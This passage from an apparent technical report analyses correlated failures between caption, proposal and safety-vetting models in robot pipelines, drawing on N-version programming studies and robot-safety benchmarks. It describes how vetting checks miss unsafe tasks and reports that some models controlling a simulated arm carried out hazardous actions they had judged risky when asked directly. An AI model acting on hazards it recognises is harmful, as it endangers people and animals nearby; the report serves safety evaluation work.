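*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to successive searches for faults in one program. A second search by the same method finds fewer faults than independence predicts, because the faults that survived the first search tend to be the ones the method is bad at finding. A second method that targets different faults can find more than independence predicts. This is a reason to expect little from running a robot's vetting prompt twice.

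### The Knight–Leveson experiment

By the mid-1980s, engineers were already using two versions of critical programs in the Airbus A310 and on Swedish railways. Analyses of the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

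Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. It produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, and a single wrong one counted as a failure. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

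Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate the probability that no program or exactly one program would fail on an input if failures were independent, then subtracted this from 1 to get the probability of a joint failure. They report the resulting test statistic, z = 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level, but not the expected number of joint failures. That number is about 126 (own calculation from their published figures), so joint failures were about ten times as common as independence predicts.

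A common education doesn't seem to explain the result, because all the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. One fault was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

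In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced some joint failures to equivalent mistakes and others to apparently different mistakes that the same unusual inputs exposed. They concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would probably not have reduced joint failures much.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the multi-version method, repeatedly criticized the experiment, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

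The critics blamed a casual classroom process and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the programmers had done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. Programs in one UCLA experiment failed on 27%, though they grant that its test inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much variety, since its specification was 6 pages long and the one in a later UCLA study was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that their specification was short because it let programmers choose their algorithms, while the longer one prescribed algorithms and so made the programs more alike.

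Another dispute was over what counts as failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it can't produce an answer when one is needed. This dispute hardly matters for vetting, because two models that accept a dangerous task for different bad reasons have both let it through.

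The critics also cited the UCLA study as a contrary result. Knight and Leveson pointed out that it had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study did test for independence, using 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected it.

The reply is convincing on independence. The objection about scale is stronger as a reason to limit how far the result is generalised, and Knight and Leveson themselves restrict their conclusion to the problem they used. Redundancy still helped in their experiment. A majority vote among three of their programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs.

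Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used five coding tools, models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The main mistake was again geometric. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Difficult inputs alone would be unlikely to produce this overlap, so the models had probably learned the same mistake. Voting still helped, reducing average failures from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

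### Where a robot pipeline differs

Knight and Leveson's programs ran in parallel on the same radar data, did the same job, and didn't read one another's output. Two vetting models that judge the same image and task are in much the same position, so the experiment is a good reason not to multiply their miss rates. But the factor of ten doesn't carry over, because joint failures can be ten times as common as independence predicts only when failures are rare.

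The analogy breaks down when the vetting model reads the caption. Eckhardt and Lee, and Littlewood and Miller after them, assume that failures are independent once the scene is fixed. In a pipeline, a vetting miss can depend on what the caption model happened to write about that scene. The formula then needs another term:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + E[c(x)]

Here A is the caption model, B is the vetting model, and c(x) is the covariance between their failures over repeated runs on the same scene. Suppose the knife scene leads to an unsafe proposal every time. The caption is wrong in half the runs, and vetting misses 90% of the proposals after a wrong caption and 10% after a right one. Each stage fails half the time, so if their failures were independent, both would fail in 25% of runs. Instead, both fail in 45%. Difficulty does not vary because there is only one scene,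 so the whole excess comes from caption errors passed on to vetting.

Repeated runs can help identify errors that one stage passes to the next. Caption models often choose their words with some randomness, so the same image of a knife may be captioned "knife" in one run and "spoon" in the next, even though the scene and the models haven't changed. If safety vetting misses unsafe tasks mostly in the "spoon" runs, the difficulty of the scene can't explain the pattern. If the caption is wrong every time, the developer has to supply a correct one for comparison.

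Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed a system closer to the robot pipeline, in which a primary component does the work and a checker then looks for errors in its output. The share of errors the checker catches depends on the primary, because the checker's inputs include the primary's output. Likewise, a vetting model's miss rate depends on the caption model and proposal model that come before it. Popov and Strigini observe that engineers nevertheless trust checkers more readily than duplicate programs, partly because a checker does a different job and so seems unlikely to fail on the same cases.

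A more accurate caption model can therefore let more unsafe tasks reach the robot. It might stop inventing absurd objects, which vetting used to reject, but occasionally list a knife as a spoon, which vetting could miss.

Popov and Strigini also warn against measuring a checker separately on each kind of case and then averaging the results by how common each kind is. Suppose a checker catches 95% of a model's errors in easy scenes and 40% in hard ones. If 90% of scenes are easy and 10% are hard, the weighted average is 89.5%. But at the failure rates in the earlier table, 77% of the errors happen in hard scenes, so the checker catches only 53% of all the model's errors.

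One way to avoid this problem is to make the second safeguard so simple that its failures don't vary with the scene. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) considers pairing a complex component, which presumably has faults, with one simple enough to support a plausible claim that it has none. A force limit on a robot arm might qualify, though it would not help in the knife scene.

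## Estimating conditional failure rates from labelled runs

In the 1,000-scene example, vetting accepted 18 of the 30 unsafe proposals that followed a wrong description, a miss rate of 60%. Measuring this rate on a real robot requires a complete log and a set of human labels, but no change to the robot, so it is usually the first measurement a developer can make.

### Logging and labelling

The log must record each stage's input and output. For a pipeline like AutoRT, that means the camera image, the caption, the full prompts, every proposed task, and the verdict and stated reason for each task. The log should also include the control mode, the model versions, and an identifier linking each proposal to its scene. Saving only attempted tasks would lose most of the data, because AutoRT attempts just one accepted task per scene.

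One person compares the caption with the scene and records anything missing, made up or wrong. A second person, who sees the scene but not the caption, decides whether each proposed task would be unsafe there. Seeing the caption could bias this decision, since someone who has just read "spoon" may assume that a handle sticking out from under a napkin belongs to a spoon. Neither person sees the vetting verdict, because it could sway close calls and make the miss rate look too low. Comparing the second person's labels with the logged verdicts gives the vetting misses.

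A third person can check the reasons for the verdicts separately. If a vetting model rejects "pick knife" on the grounds that knives are too heavy, its verdict is correct, but it may well accept the next sharp object.

The labellers need a better view than the robot had. If they work from the robot's image, they will miss a blade under a napkin just as the models did, and they will label the task as safe and vetting's decision to accept it as correct. Staff who set up a scene can write down every object in it, or someone can photograph the counter from several sides.

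A wrong caption and an unsafe proposal can also occur in the same scene without being related. Suppose the caption calls the knife a spoon, the proposal is "unplug the kettle", and vetting accepts it. A simple cross-table counts this as a miss after a misperception, although a correct caption would probably not have changed the outcome. It therefore helps to label whether the caption error concerns the thing that makes the task unsafe. *Fine-MFA* (2026), a study of AI agents that work from text and images, uses a protocol of this kind. Two annotators independently mark where an error began and at which stage, cite the records that support their choice, and trace the error's effects on later steps.

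Labelling mistakes distort the estimated miss rate most when unsafe tasks are rare. In the 1,000-scene example, 934 proposals were safe. If labellers wrongly marked 2% of them as unsafe, and vetting had accepted them all, apparent misses would rise from 21 to about 40 and the miss rate from 32% to 47%.

Errors of that size are realistic. For *EmbodiSafety*, a benchmark of 1,632 robot decisions, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three experts relabel 320 of the decisions blind. Their majority vote matched the benchmark's answer in 94% of the single-image cases and 92% of the multi-image ones. The experts chose among four or six kinds of response, so labelling tasks simply as safe or unsafe may be easier. Even so, a second person should check the accepted tasks labelled "unsafe" and a random sample of the other tasks, because checking only the apparent misses could lower the miss rate but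 never raise it.

A model can help with the labelling, but preferably not one that resembles the models under test. For EmbodiSafety, experts re-examined an annotation only if a first expert or GPT-6-astra had flagged it, and GPT-6-astra was later among the models scored on the benchmark. A mistake that both the first expert and GPT-6-astra missed would have stayed in the answer key, probably in GPT-6-astra's favour.

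### Scoring captions against simulator records

In simulation, the software already records what is on the counter. AI2-THOR, a widely used simulator of household rooms, lists the objects and their states for each view. To score a caption, a developer selects the objects and properties that matter under the robot's safety rules, matches the caption's wording to them, and counts omissions, inventions and misstatements separately.

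A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter. *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on AI2-THOR, scores perception as the share of the objects in a scene that an agent names. This score doesn't fall when the agent invents an object, and it gives every object the same weight. In a room with 16 objects, about the benchmark's average, a list that leaves out only the knife would score 94%. The five agents tested scored 100% on harmless instructions and at least 95% on hazardous ones. Liu and colleagues attribute these scores partly to an adapter that translates the agents' object names into the simulator's, but a lenient translation could count a wrong name as correct.

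Simulator records also cover only what the simulator represents. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, point out that AI2-THOR cannot test for bacterial cross-contamination, so a caption that omits raw chicken juice on a chopping board would not be penalised. It also helps to list the objects present separately from those visible to the camera, because a caption model that overlooks a knife in plain view has a different problem from one that can't see the knife.

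### Why rejected tasks need labels

Estimating the miss rate requires labels on both accepted and rejected tasks, even though only the accepted ones could do harm, because the miss rate is the share of all unsafe proposals that vetting accepts. If 14 accepted tasks are unsafe, the miss rate is 100% if vetting caught no other unsafe tasks, but 10% if it caught another 126. Labels on rejected tasks also show how many safe tasks vetting turns away, which matters because a vetting stage can reach a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything.

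If the log is too long to label in full, people can label a sample, as long as the calculation corrects for the sampling rates. Suppose vetting accepted 9,000 tasks and rejected 1,000, and people label 500 of each at random. They find 10 unsafe tasks in the accepted sample and 250 in the rejected one. Each labelled task represents 18 tasks in the accepted group or 2 in the rejected group, so the log contains about 180 misses (unsafe tasks accepted) and 500 catches (unsafe tasks rejected), a miss rate of 26%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 10 out of 260, or 4%.

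### AutoRT's 259 tasks

AutoRT proposed 259 tasks in a sample of 64 scenes. Ahn and colleagues labelled each task, including the rejected ones, by whether it was safe and feasible to collect.

| Label | Vetting rejected | Vetting accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 17 | 14 | 31 |
| Acceptable | 28 | 200 | 228 |
| Total | 45 | 214 | 259 |

Ahn and colleagues emphasise that the share of acceptable tasks rose from 88% before vetting to 93% after it. They also report that vetting caught only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, a miss rate of 45%. Vetting did better than chance, since rejecting 45 tasks at random would have caught about five of the unsuitable ones. But by our calculation from the published totals, 28 of its 45 rejections were of tasks the robot could have done, which is 12% of all acceptable tasks.

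All 14 misses occurred when AutoRT was proposing tasks for a human operator. In that mode, it was prompted to propose varied tasks and exclude simple pick-and-place, and Ahn and colleagues attribute the misses to this emphasis on diversity. The operators refused all 14 tasks, which is good evidence for keeping an operator in the loop, but operators carried out only about 4% of AutoRT's episodes.

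This doesn't show that vetting was reliable for scripted picks, because the published counts don't break down the 31 unsuitable tasks by control mode. Vetting may have caught many unsuitable scripted picks or had none to catch. The misses may also come from very few scenes. At three tasks per scripted scene and ten per other scene, 259 tasks would fit about 54 scripted scenes and 10 others (a rough calculation made for this report). All 14 misses would then come from ten scenes or fewer, which is weaker evidence than 14 misses in 14 scenes.

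The sample can't give a miss rate for unsafe tasks, because "safe and feasible" is a single label. A task that needs two arms and a task that involves a knife both count as unsuitable. Vetting rejected 17 unsuitable tasks and accepted 14. If those 14 were all merely infeasible, vetting missed no unsafe tasks, but if they were the only unsafe ones, it missed all of them.

The sample also cannot show how vetting performs after a misperception, because Ahn and colleagues published no labels for the captions. Suppose 10 of the 31 unsuitable tasks followed a wrong caption. Vetting might have missed all 10 of those and 4 of the other 21, which would make it useless as a backup for perception. Or it might have missed none of the 10 and 14 of the other 21. Both splits fit the table. Ahn and colleagues also do not say whether the labellers looked at the scene or only at the text. Labellers who saw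 only the text could not detect errors passed on from perception.

Checking 64 captions is perhaps a day's work. If Google DeepMind still has the images and captions, someone could fill in the missing labels without running a robot.

### What safety benchmarks publish

More recent benchmarks for robots and simulated household agents are much larger than AutoRT's sample, but their published results mostly give one rate per stage. Liu and colleagues say they evaluated perception, planning and action independently, and they report a separate percentage for each. *CAPSafe* (2026) leaves out perception so that perception errors can't confound its tests of safety reasoning. Choi and colleagues tested their vetting models on prepared action sequences with a correct risk label at every step, so a planner's mistakes couldn't reach the vetting models.

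Separate tests help a developer find the weakest component, but combining their results can mislead. Wu and colleagues measured their perception system on 30 scenes, where its scene descriptions were 76.3% accurate. They then tested the planner and its rule-based verifier on scene records that people had checked by hand, and found no hazardous actions. This second result applies only when the descriptions are correct. Wu and colleagues warn that if the perception system overlooked something like a chemical bottle, the verifier couldn't detect the hazard, but the two tests can't show how often this would lead to a dangerous plan.

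Some studies trace whole episodes but record only one root cause for each failure. *HumanCLAW* (2026) does this when testing whether vision-language models can control a simulated human body. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) similarly argues for finding the first error in a navigation agent's chain of perception, memory, planning and decision. A single cause is sensible for deciding what to repair, but an episode in which the caption and the vetting both failed would be recorded under only one of them, so the labels would not give the joint failure rate.

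EmbodiSafety comes closest to conditional reporting. Cui and colleagues check, in order, whether the model chose the right kind of response (such as refusing or asking for help), identified the risk, and proposed an action that would work. On multi-image cases, GPT-6-astra passed the first check 72.6% of the time, the first two 65.6% of the time, and all three 57.2% of the time. It passed the second check in 90% of the cases where it had passed the first (own calculation from the published rates).

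But the evaluation stops at the first failure, so it did not score whether GPT-6-astra had understood the risk in the other 27.4% of cases. In the 1,000-scene example, the same method would give vetting's 8% miss rate after a correct description but not its 60% miss rate after a wrong one. Filling this gap would take little extra work, because each response already includes a risk explanation and a proposed action that the judge could score.

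*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pairs two outcomes on the same scene. One copy of a model looks for hazards while another plans a kitchen task, and the two count as aligned when the planner deals with a hazard that the first copy recognises. The planner doesn't receive the first copy's answer, and it gets the correct history of actions at every step, specifically to prevent cascading errors. The design can show that two abilities fail on the same scenes, but it excludes passed-on errors. The VLAN navigation benchmark publishes joint failure rates, but not for vetting.

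*SEAM* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, is a good model for reporting. It publishes a full cross-table of whether a model flags a harm when asked about the pages and whether it commits that harm when acting. The models flagged most of the harms they went on to carry out, which separate rates for flagging and committing harms could not have established. A robot benchmark could publish the same kind of table, with the caption's correctness in the rows and the vetting verdict in the columns.

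### Estimating error rates from agreement

Labelling is slow, and a developer may have thousands of unlabelled runs. *Latent-class estimation*, a method from medical testing, tries to recover error rates from how often several imperfect tests agree. Suppose three vetting models judge the same tasks. Let π be the unknown share of tasks that are unsafe, aᵢ the chance that model i rejects an unsafe task, and bᵢ the chance that it rejects a safe one. If the models' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, the chance that the first two reject a task and the third accepts it is

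P(reject, reject, accept) = π · a₁a₂(1 − a₃) + (1 − π) · b₁b₂(1 − b₃)

There are eight such patterns, and their frequencies must add up to 1, so the log provides seven independent numbers for estimating seven unknowns. A computer can therefore search for the values that best reproduce the log, but there are no numbers left over to test whether the errors are independent.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, used the method on driving data from cars with lane-keeping systems, where no one had labelled when the lane markings were hard to see. They combined the dashboard's lane status, a separate camera system's confidence and the driver's steering over 37,353 seconds of driving. They estimated that the dashboard reported a problem in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to see.

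Both vision systems looked at the same road, so a faded line could fool both. Yang and colleagues explain that the method then counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy. They couldn't determine the strength of this correlation from three signals, so they repeated the estimate with three assumed strengths and got 39% to 45%. Their main conclusion held, but the estimate for Honda fell from 79% to as low as 58%.

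A robot pipeline can do much worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed tasks are unsafe, and the caption omits the hazard in 60 of them. Two vetting models read only the caption, so both accept those 60 and reject the other 40. A third model reads the image and rejects 80% of unsafe tasks, whether or not the caption mentions the hazard. No model rejects a safe task.

| Two caption-based models | Image-based model | Tasks | Actually unsafe |
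|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | Rejects | 32 | 32 |
| Both reject | Accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Both accept | Rejects | 48 | 48 |
| Both accept | Accepts | 912 | 12 |

Without the last column, latent-class estimation reproduces the counts perfectly but gives the wrong rates. The estimates are that 4% of tasks are unsafe, that the caption-based models catch all of them, and that the image-based model wrongly rejects 5% of safe tasks. In fact, the caption-based models miss 60% of unsafe tasks, and all 48 of the image-based model's supposed false alarms are real hazards. A developer who trusted the estimates might remove the only model that catches hazards the others miss. A fourth model would supply spare patterns for testing independence, but probably wouldn't help much if it also read the caption.

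Gorbett and colleagues found this kind of failure in real data. They used a related method, the Dawid–Skene estimator, to estimate an upper bound on how often two language models both accept the same false claim. For claims about the sentiment of film reviews, the measured rate exceeded this bound for 51 of 78 model pairs.

### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs neither labels nor an assumption of independence. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever one it is. The share of pairs in which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a guaranteed minimum for the joint error rate.

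Their example uses 100 pairs of opposite claims about which of two numbers is larger, such as 61 and 72. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The joint error rate is 10%, and the check gives a floor of 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model doesn't contradict itself, so the check can't certify the shared error.

The hidden errors include cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and look just like two correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts are not enough to determine how often this happens, because swapping which claim is true would turn correct agreement into shared error without changing any verdict. The share of shared errors that the floor catches therefore depends on how often the models contradict themselves. In the paper's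 experiments, it caught 71% to 98% of shared errors in the models' text answers, partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. After correction for that tendency, it caught 30% to 78%.

For a robot, the paired claims might be "the object beside the sponge has a sharp edge" and "the object beside the sponge has no sharp edge". Gorbett and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails unless exactly one claim in each pair is true. "The mug is full" and "the mug is empty" don't meet this condition, because both are false of a half-full mug.

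The larger problem for this pipeline is that errors passed from one stage to the next are usually consistent. Given the caption "spoon", a vetting model will agree with the caption model, both denying that the object is sharp and confirming that it isn't. The floor could therefore be close to zero even if vetting missed every hazard missing from the caption. A high floor is a good reason to worry, but a low one isn't evidence of redundancy.

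Disagreements and contradictions are still useful for deciding which cases to label first, but the labelled set also needs a random sample of cases in which every model agreed. In the example with three vetting models, 12 of the 912 tasks that all three accepted were unsafe, and only someone who looked at the scene could have found them.

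## Replacing model captions with ground-truth scene descriptions

Labelled runs can't show whether a wrong caption caused a vetting miss or whether the vetting model would have missed the problem even with a correct caption. To find out, a developer can replace the caption with a ground-truth description, taken from simulator records or written by someone who has inspected the scene, and run the later stages again. If those stages take only text as input, as in AutoRT's published design, the rerun needs a log and some computing time but no robot.

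### The four-cell design

Task proposal and safety vetting can each read either the model's caption or the ground-truth description, and every scene goes through all four combinations. The vetting prompt needs a slot for the scene description. AutoRT's has none, so anyone testing AutoRT this way would have to add one in all four combinations. Adding it only when vetting reads the ground truth would mix the effect of a correct description with the effect of having a description at all.

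In the invented example of 1,000 scenes, the model's caption is wrong in 100. In the other 900, three unsafe tasks pass safety vetting whichever description the stages read.

| Proposal stage reads | Vetting stage reads | Unsafe proposals in the 100 misdescribed scenes | Of these, accepted | Accepted in all 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model caption | Model caption | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| Model caption | Ground truth | 30 | 6 | 9 |
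| Ground truth | Model caption | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Ground truth | Ground truth | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Giving the proposal and vetting stages ground-truth scene descriptions prevents 16 of the 21 accepted unsafe tasks, so perception errors passed to those stages caused an estimated 16 of them. Giving the descriptions to vetting alone prevents 12. The proposals stay the same, so the whole change comes from vetting, and 12 is roughly the most a developer could prevent by giving vetting its own view of the scene, even a perfect one. Giving the descriptions to the proposal stage alone prevents 14, because it then proposes fewer unsafe tasks.

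Separately, the two swaps prevent 12 and 14 tasks, but together they prevent only 16, because a correct description at either stage would stop many of the same tasks. A developer who tries only one swap therefore can't work out how many more tasks the other would prevent.

Changing the description given to the proposal stage also changes which tasks it proposes, so the miss rate becomes a poor basis for comparison. In the misdescribed scenes, vetting misses 20% of unsafe proposals (6 of 30) when it alone has the ground truth and 25% (2 of 8) when both stages have it. The rate is higher in the second case even though fewer unsafe tasks get through, because the proposal stage no longer suggests many of the tasks that vetting would have caught. The number of accepted unsafe tasks per scene is a more reliable measure. Proposals also vary from run to run, so each cell needs several sets of proposals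 per scene.

Five unsafe tasks still get through when both stages read the ground truth. If the ground truth is right about everything that matters for safety, these can't be errors passed on from perception. The proposal stage can still pass on errors of its own, for instance by shortening "bread knife" to "utensil". The models may also misapply the rules or lack the same piece of knowledge, such as what a mandoline is. Two of the five tasks come from the 100 scenes that the caption model had misdescribed, which is six times the rate in the other 900. This dependence remains even with correct descriptions, so those scenes probably contain things that are hard for several models.

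The two mixed cells are harder to interpret because a proposal's wording also carries information about the scene. If only the proposal stage reads the ground truth and it suggests "pick knife", vetting can reject the task under AutoRT's rule about sharp objects even though its own description lists a spoon. If only vetting reads the ground truth, it may reject "pick spoon" because there is no spoon on the counter. That verdict is correct, but the same reason would offer no protection on a counter that held both a spoon and a knife. The logged reasons show how often vetting rejects a task because the object is missing.

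### Boxes, captions and layouts in IS-Bench

Most published tests change the input of one model at a time, and many provide correct text alongside the camera image instead of replacing a caption. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. Some risks appear only after the agent acts, such as when it opens a cabinet and finds a dirty plate. In one experiment, the agents received the images along with boxes marking each object's position, captions that the models wrote themselves, or a ground-truth description of the initial layout.

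Before planning, each agent also listed the hazards it expected, and its safety awareness score is the share of annotated hazards that appear on this list. Adding boxes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 47.8% to 65.7%, and most other models improved too. The boxes mark positions without labelling anything as dangerous, and they cover only visible objects, so a plate in a closed cabinet gets no box until the agent opens the door. The improvement is therefore fairly clear evidence that perception was limiting these models.

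Adding a model's own caption lowered safety awareness for most models, including GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues suggest that the captions left out the exact spatial and functional relationships that make a scene dangerous. Such omissions would be a serious problem in a pipeline where the caption is the only source of information about the scene. But the published caption prompt ends with an instruction to output only safety tips, apparently left over from another prompt, so some of the captions may not have been ordinary descriptions.

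The ground-truth layout raised the rate of safe success (tasks completed with every safety condition met) and made agents more likely to take precautions before a risky step. Lu and colleagues warn that the text may have leaked the answer, and their other results make this plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 30% of the precautions its actions required when the prompt gave a general reminder to be careful, and all of them when the prompt listed the safety conditions. A description that comes close to listing the dangers would therefore mostly test whether a model follows instructions, rather than whether it recognises hazards.

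### Recognising and removing hazards in SafetyALFRED

In a larger comparison in April 2026, Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested eleven models on six kinds of kitchen hazard, with camera images alone and with images plus a ground-truth text description of the visible objects. Recognition meant the hazard-spotting copy of a model named the right hazard, and mitigation meant the planning copy chose the action that removes it. The table gives averages over the six hazards for five of the models.

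| Model | Recognition, image only | Recognition, with ground truth | Mitigation, image only | Mitigation, with ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 92.5% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| "Gemini 1.5 er" | 41.5% | 77.9% | 20.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 39.5% | 60.8% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 35.1% | 57.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 41.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

The benchmark's label "Gemini 1.5 er" apparently refers to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran on only 100 examples because of the cost. Its percentages are consistent with 12 to 17 examples of each hazard (own calculation), so they are rough.

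Ground-truth descriptions helped recognition a great deal, which shows that perception was limiting these models, but they helped mitigation much less. Even with the ground truth, Gemini 2.5 Pro left about 40% of hazards in place, and the best open model left 80%. Wrong descriptions can't explain these failures, but misread images still might, because the planner still had the image and could have relied on it over the text.

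### Smaller gains on ordinary tasks

On ordinary household tasks, the gains are smaller. In *PRISM*, Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.2 planner either the simulator's list of visible objects or a list that a vision-language model had written from the image. The planner completed 74.0% of tasks with the correct list and 62.0% with the model's list. The subset had only 45 tasks, so the gap is about five tasks (own calculation). The model's list was slightly worse than a correct list with 40% of its objects removed at random, which suggests that the model kept overlooking the same kinds of object.

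*OmniSmartHome* (2026) reports that a smart-home agent's goal accuracy rose from 47.1% to 51.1% when tools supplied the true positions of people and sounds instead of a model's estimates. Keeping the model's imperfect estimates but organising them differently gave an accuracy of 54.1%.

In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) found no significant gain from turning the simulator's outlines of visible objects into text and giving it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had to answer questions about a room, point its view at an object or move things around. They concluded that current models already see well enough.

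Peng and colleagues' finding is compatible with the large gains in SafetyALFRED. Correct perception can raise a score only if perception is what limits it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 3% of the tasks that required pointing its view at an object, mainly because it was bad at aiming, and knowing what is in the room doesn't fix that. The two studies also differ in how hard the perception is, since finding a mug is easier than noticing a spoon inside a microwave. Peng and colleagues tested only one model and no safety tasks, so their result is weak evidence that a vetting stage would gain nothing from better captions.

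Correct text is not always a better input than an image. In *SENTINEL* (2025), agents that read images tended to act more safely than text-only agents that read symbolic scene descriptions. But the image-reading agents also completed fewer tasks, so they may have had fewer chances to cause harm.

### Hazards the model had already seen

The 16 prevented tasks in the four-cell example count as passed-on perception errors only if the ground-truth description prevented them by correcting mistakes. The description may also help a model use something it has already seen.

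The fire hazards in SafetyALFRED are burners left on. From images alone, "Gemini 1.5 er" recognised 96.7% of them but, as a planner, mitigated only 10.2%. With the ground-truth text, recognition rose to 99.1% and mitigation to 98.1%. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, recognition rose from 95.8% to 99.5% and mitigation from 4.2% to 71.2%. The text improved mitigation much more than recognition, which was already above 95% for both models. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suggest that a planner can use compact text more easily than everything in an image.

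Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, separated perception from judgment more directly. They made pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red. For each image, they asked three open models whether the request was safe and whether the changed detail was there. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it answered the question about the detail correctly. By tracing activity inside the models, they found that information about these hazards got lost between the image and the text that follows it. Strengthening that link recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. A sentence naming the detail might also recover missed hazards, even when the model had perceived the detail correctly.

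Newer models have a similar problem. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models control a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous scenes, including one with a cat in the path of a microwave door. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When controlling the arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of episodes.

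Chang and colleagues also sorted the 1,224 harmful episodes by the short thoughts that the models wrote while acting. In 8.7% of these episodes (1.9% for GPT-6 Astra), the model mentioned the hazard or the victim but got it wrong, for example by describing a lit stove as off. In 48.7%, the model never mentioned the danger. A model that doesn't mention a cat may not have seen it, but the answers to the direct question suggest that it often did.

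With current models, a ground-truth description might prevent many unsafe tasks even if outright perceptual mistakes caused few of them. A developer can check for such mistakes by asking the caption model a direct question about each scene it misdescribed, such as "Is there a knife on the counter?" If the model answers correctly, a better caption prompt may be enough. Otherwise, the robot probably needs a better model or another camera.

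### A joint table from three published rates

Separate rates with and without ground truth don't reveal whether recognition and mitigation fail on the same hazards. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also published how often the two copies of each model agreed, and that is enough to work it out. Let Q be the share of hazards that the first copy recognised, E the share that the planner mitigated, and A the share on which the two copies agreed, meaning that both succeeded or both failed. Adding Q and E counts every hazard on which both succeeded twice, and every hazard on which only one succeeded once. Exactly one succeeded in a share 1 − A of cases, so

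Q + E = 2 · P(both succeed) + (1 − A)

P(both succeed) = (Q + E + A − 1) / 2

The formula counts shared failures as agreement, and the published results confirm this. Gemma 3 4B recognised 20.4% of the hazards involving misuse of a microwave and mitigated none, so its 79.6% agreement rate consists entirely of hazards it neither recognised nor mitigated.

For fall hazards (cabinet doors left open), "Gemini 1.5 er" had a Q of 59.6%, an E of 16.9% and an A of 53.5%. Both copies therefore succeeded on (0.596 + 0.169 + 0.535 − 1) / 2 = 15.0% of the hazards. The rest of the table follows by subtraction (own calculation from the published rates).

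| | Mitigated | Not mitigated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 15.0% | 44.6% | 59.6% |
| Not recognised | 1.9% | 38.5% | 40.4% |
| Total | 16.9% | 83.1% | 100% |

Mitigation failed for 75% of the recognised hazards and 95% of the unrecognised ones. Both copies failed on 38.5% of hazards, compared with 33.6% under independence. The correlation ρ is 0.27, which looks weak, but with these failure rates it could not exceed 0.37. (These are also own calculations.)

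Both copies of the model had the ground-truth text, and neither read the other's answer, so the dependence can't come from a wrong description passed from one stage to the next. It more likely comes from a shared weakness, since the model may often fail to regard an open cabinet door as dangerous, whichever job it is doing. But the main problem here is that the planner left three quarters of the hazards in place even when the other copy had recognised them.

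The direction can also reverse. For objects lying on a dirty floor, the same model's mitigation failed for 94% of recognised hazards and 79% of unrecognised ones (own calculation), although the second rate is based on only about 33 hazards. A single table for all six hazard types would hide this difference and could also create dependence by mixing easy hazards with hard ones.

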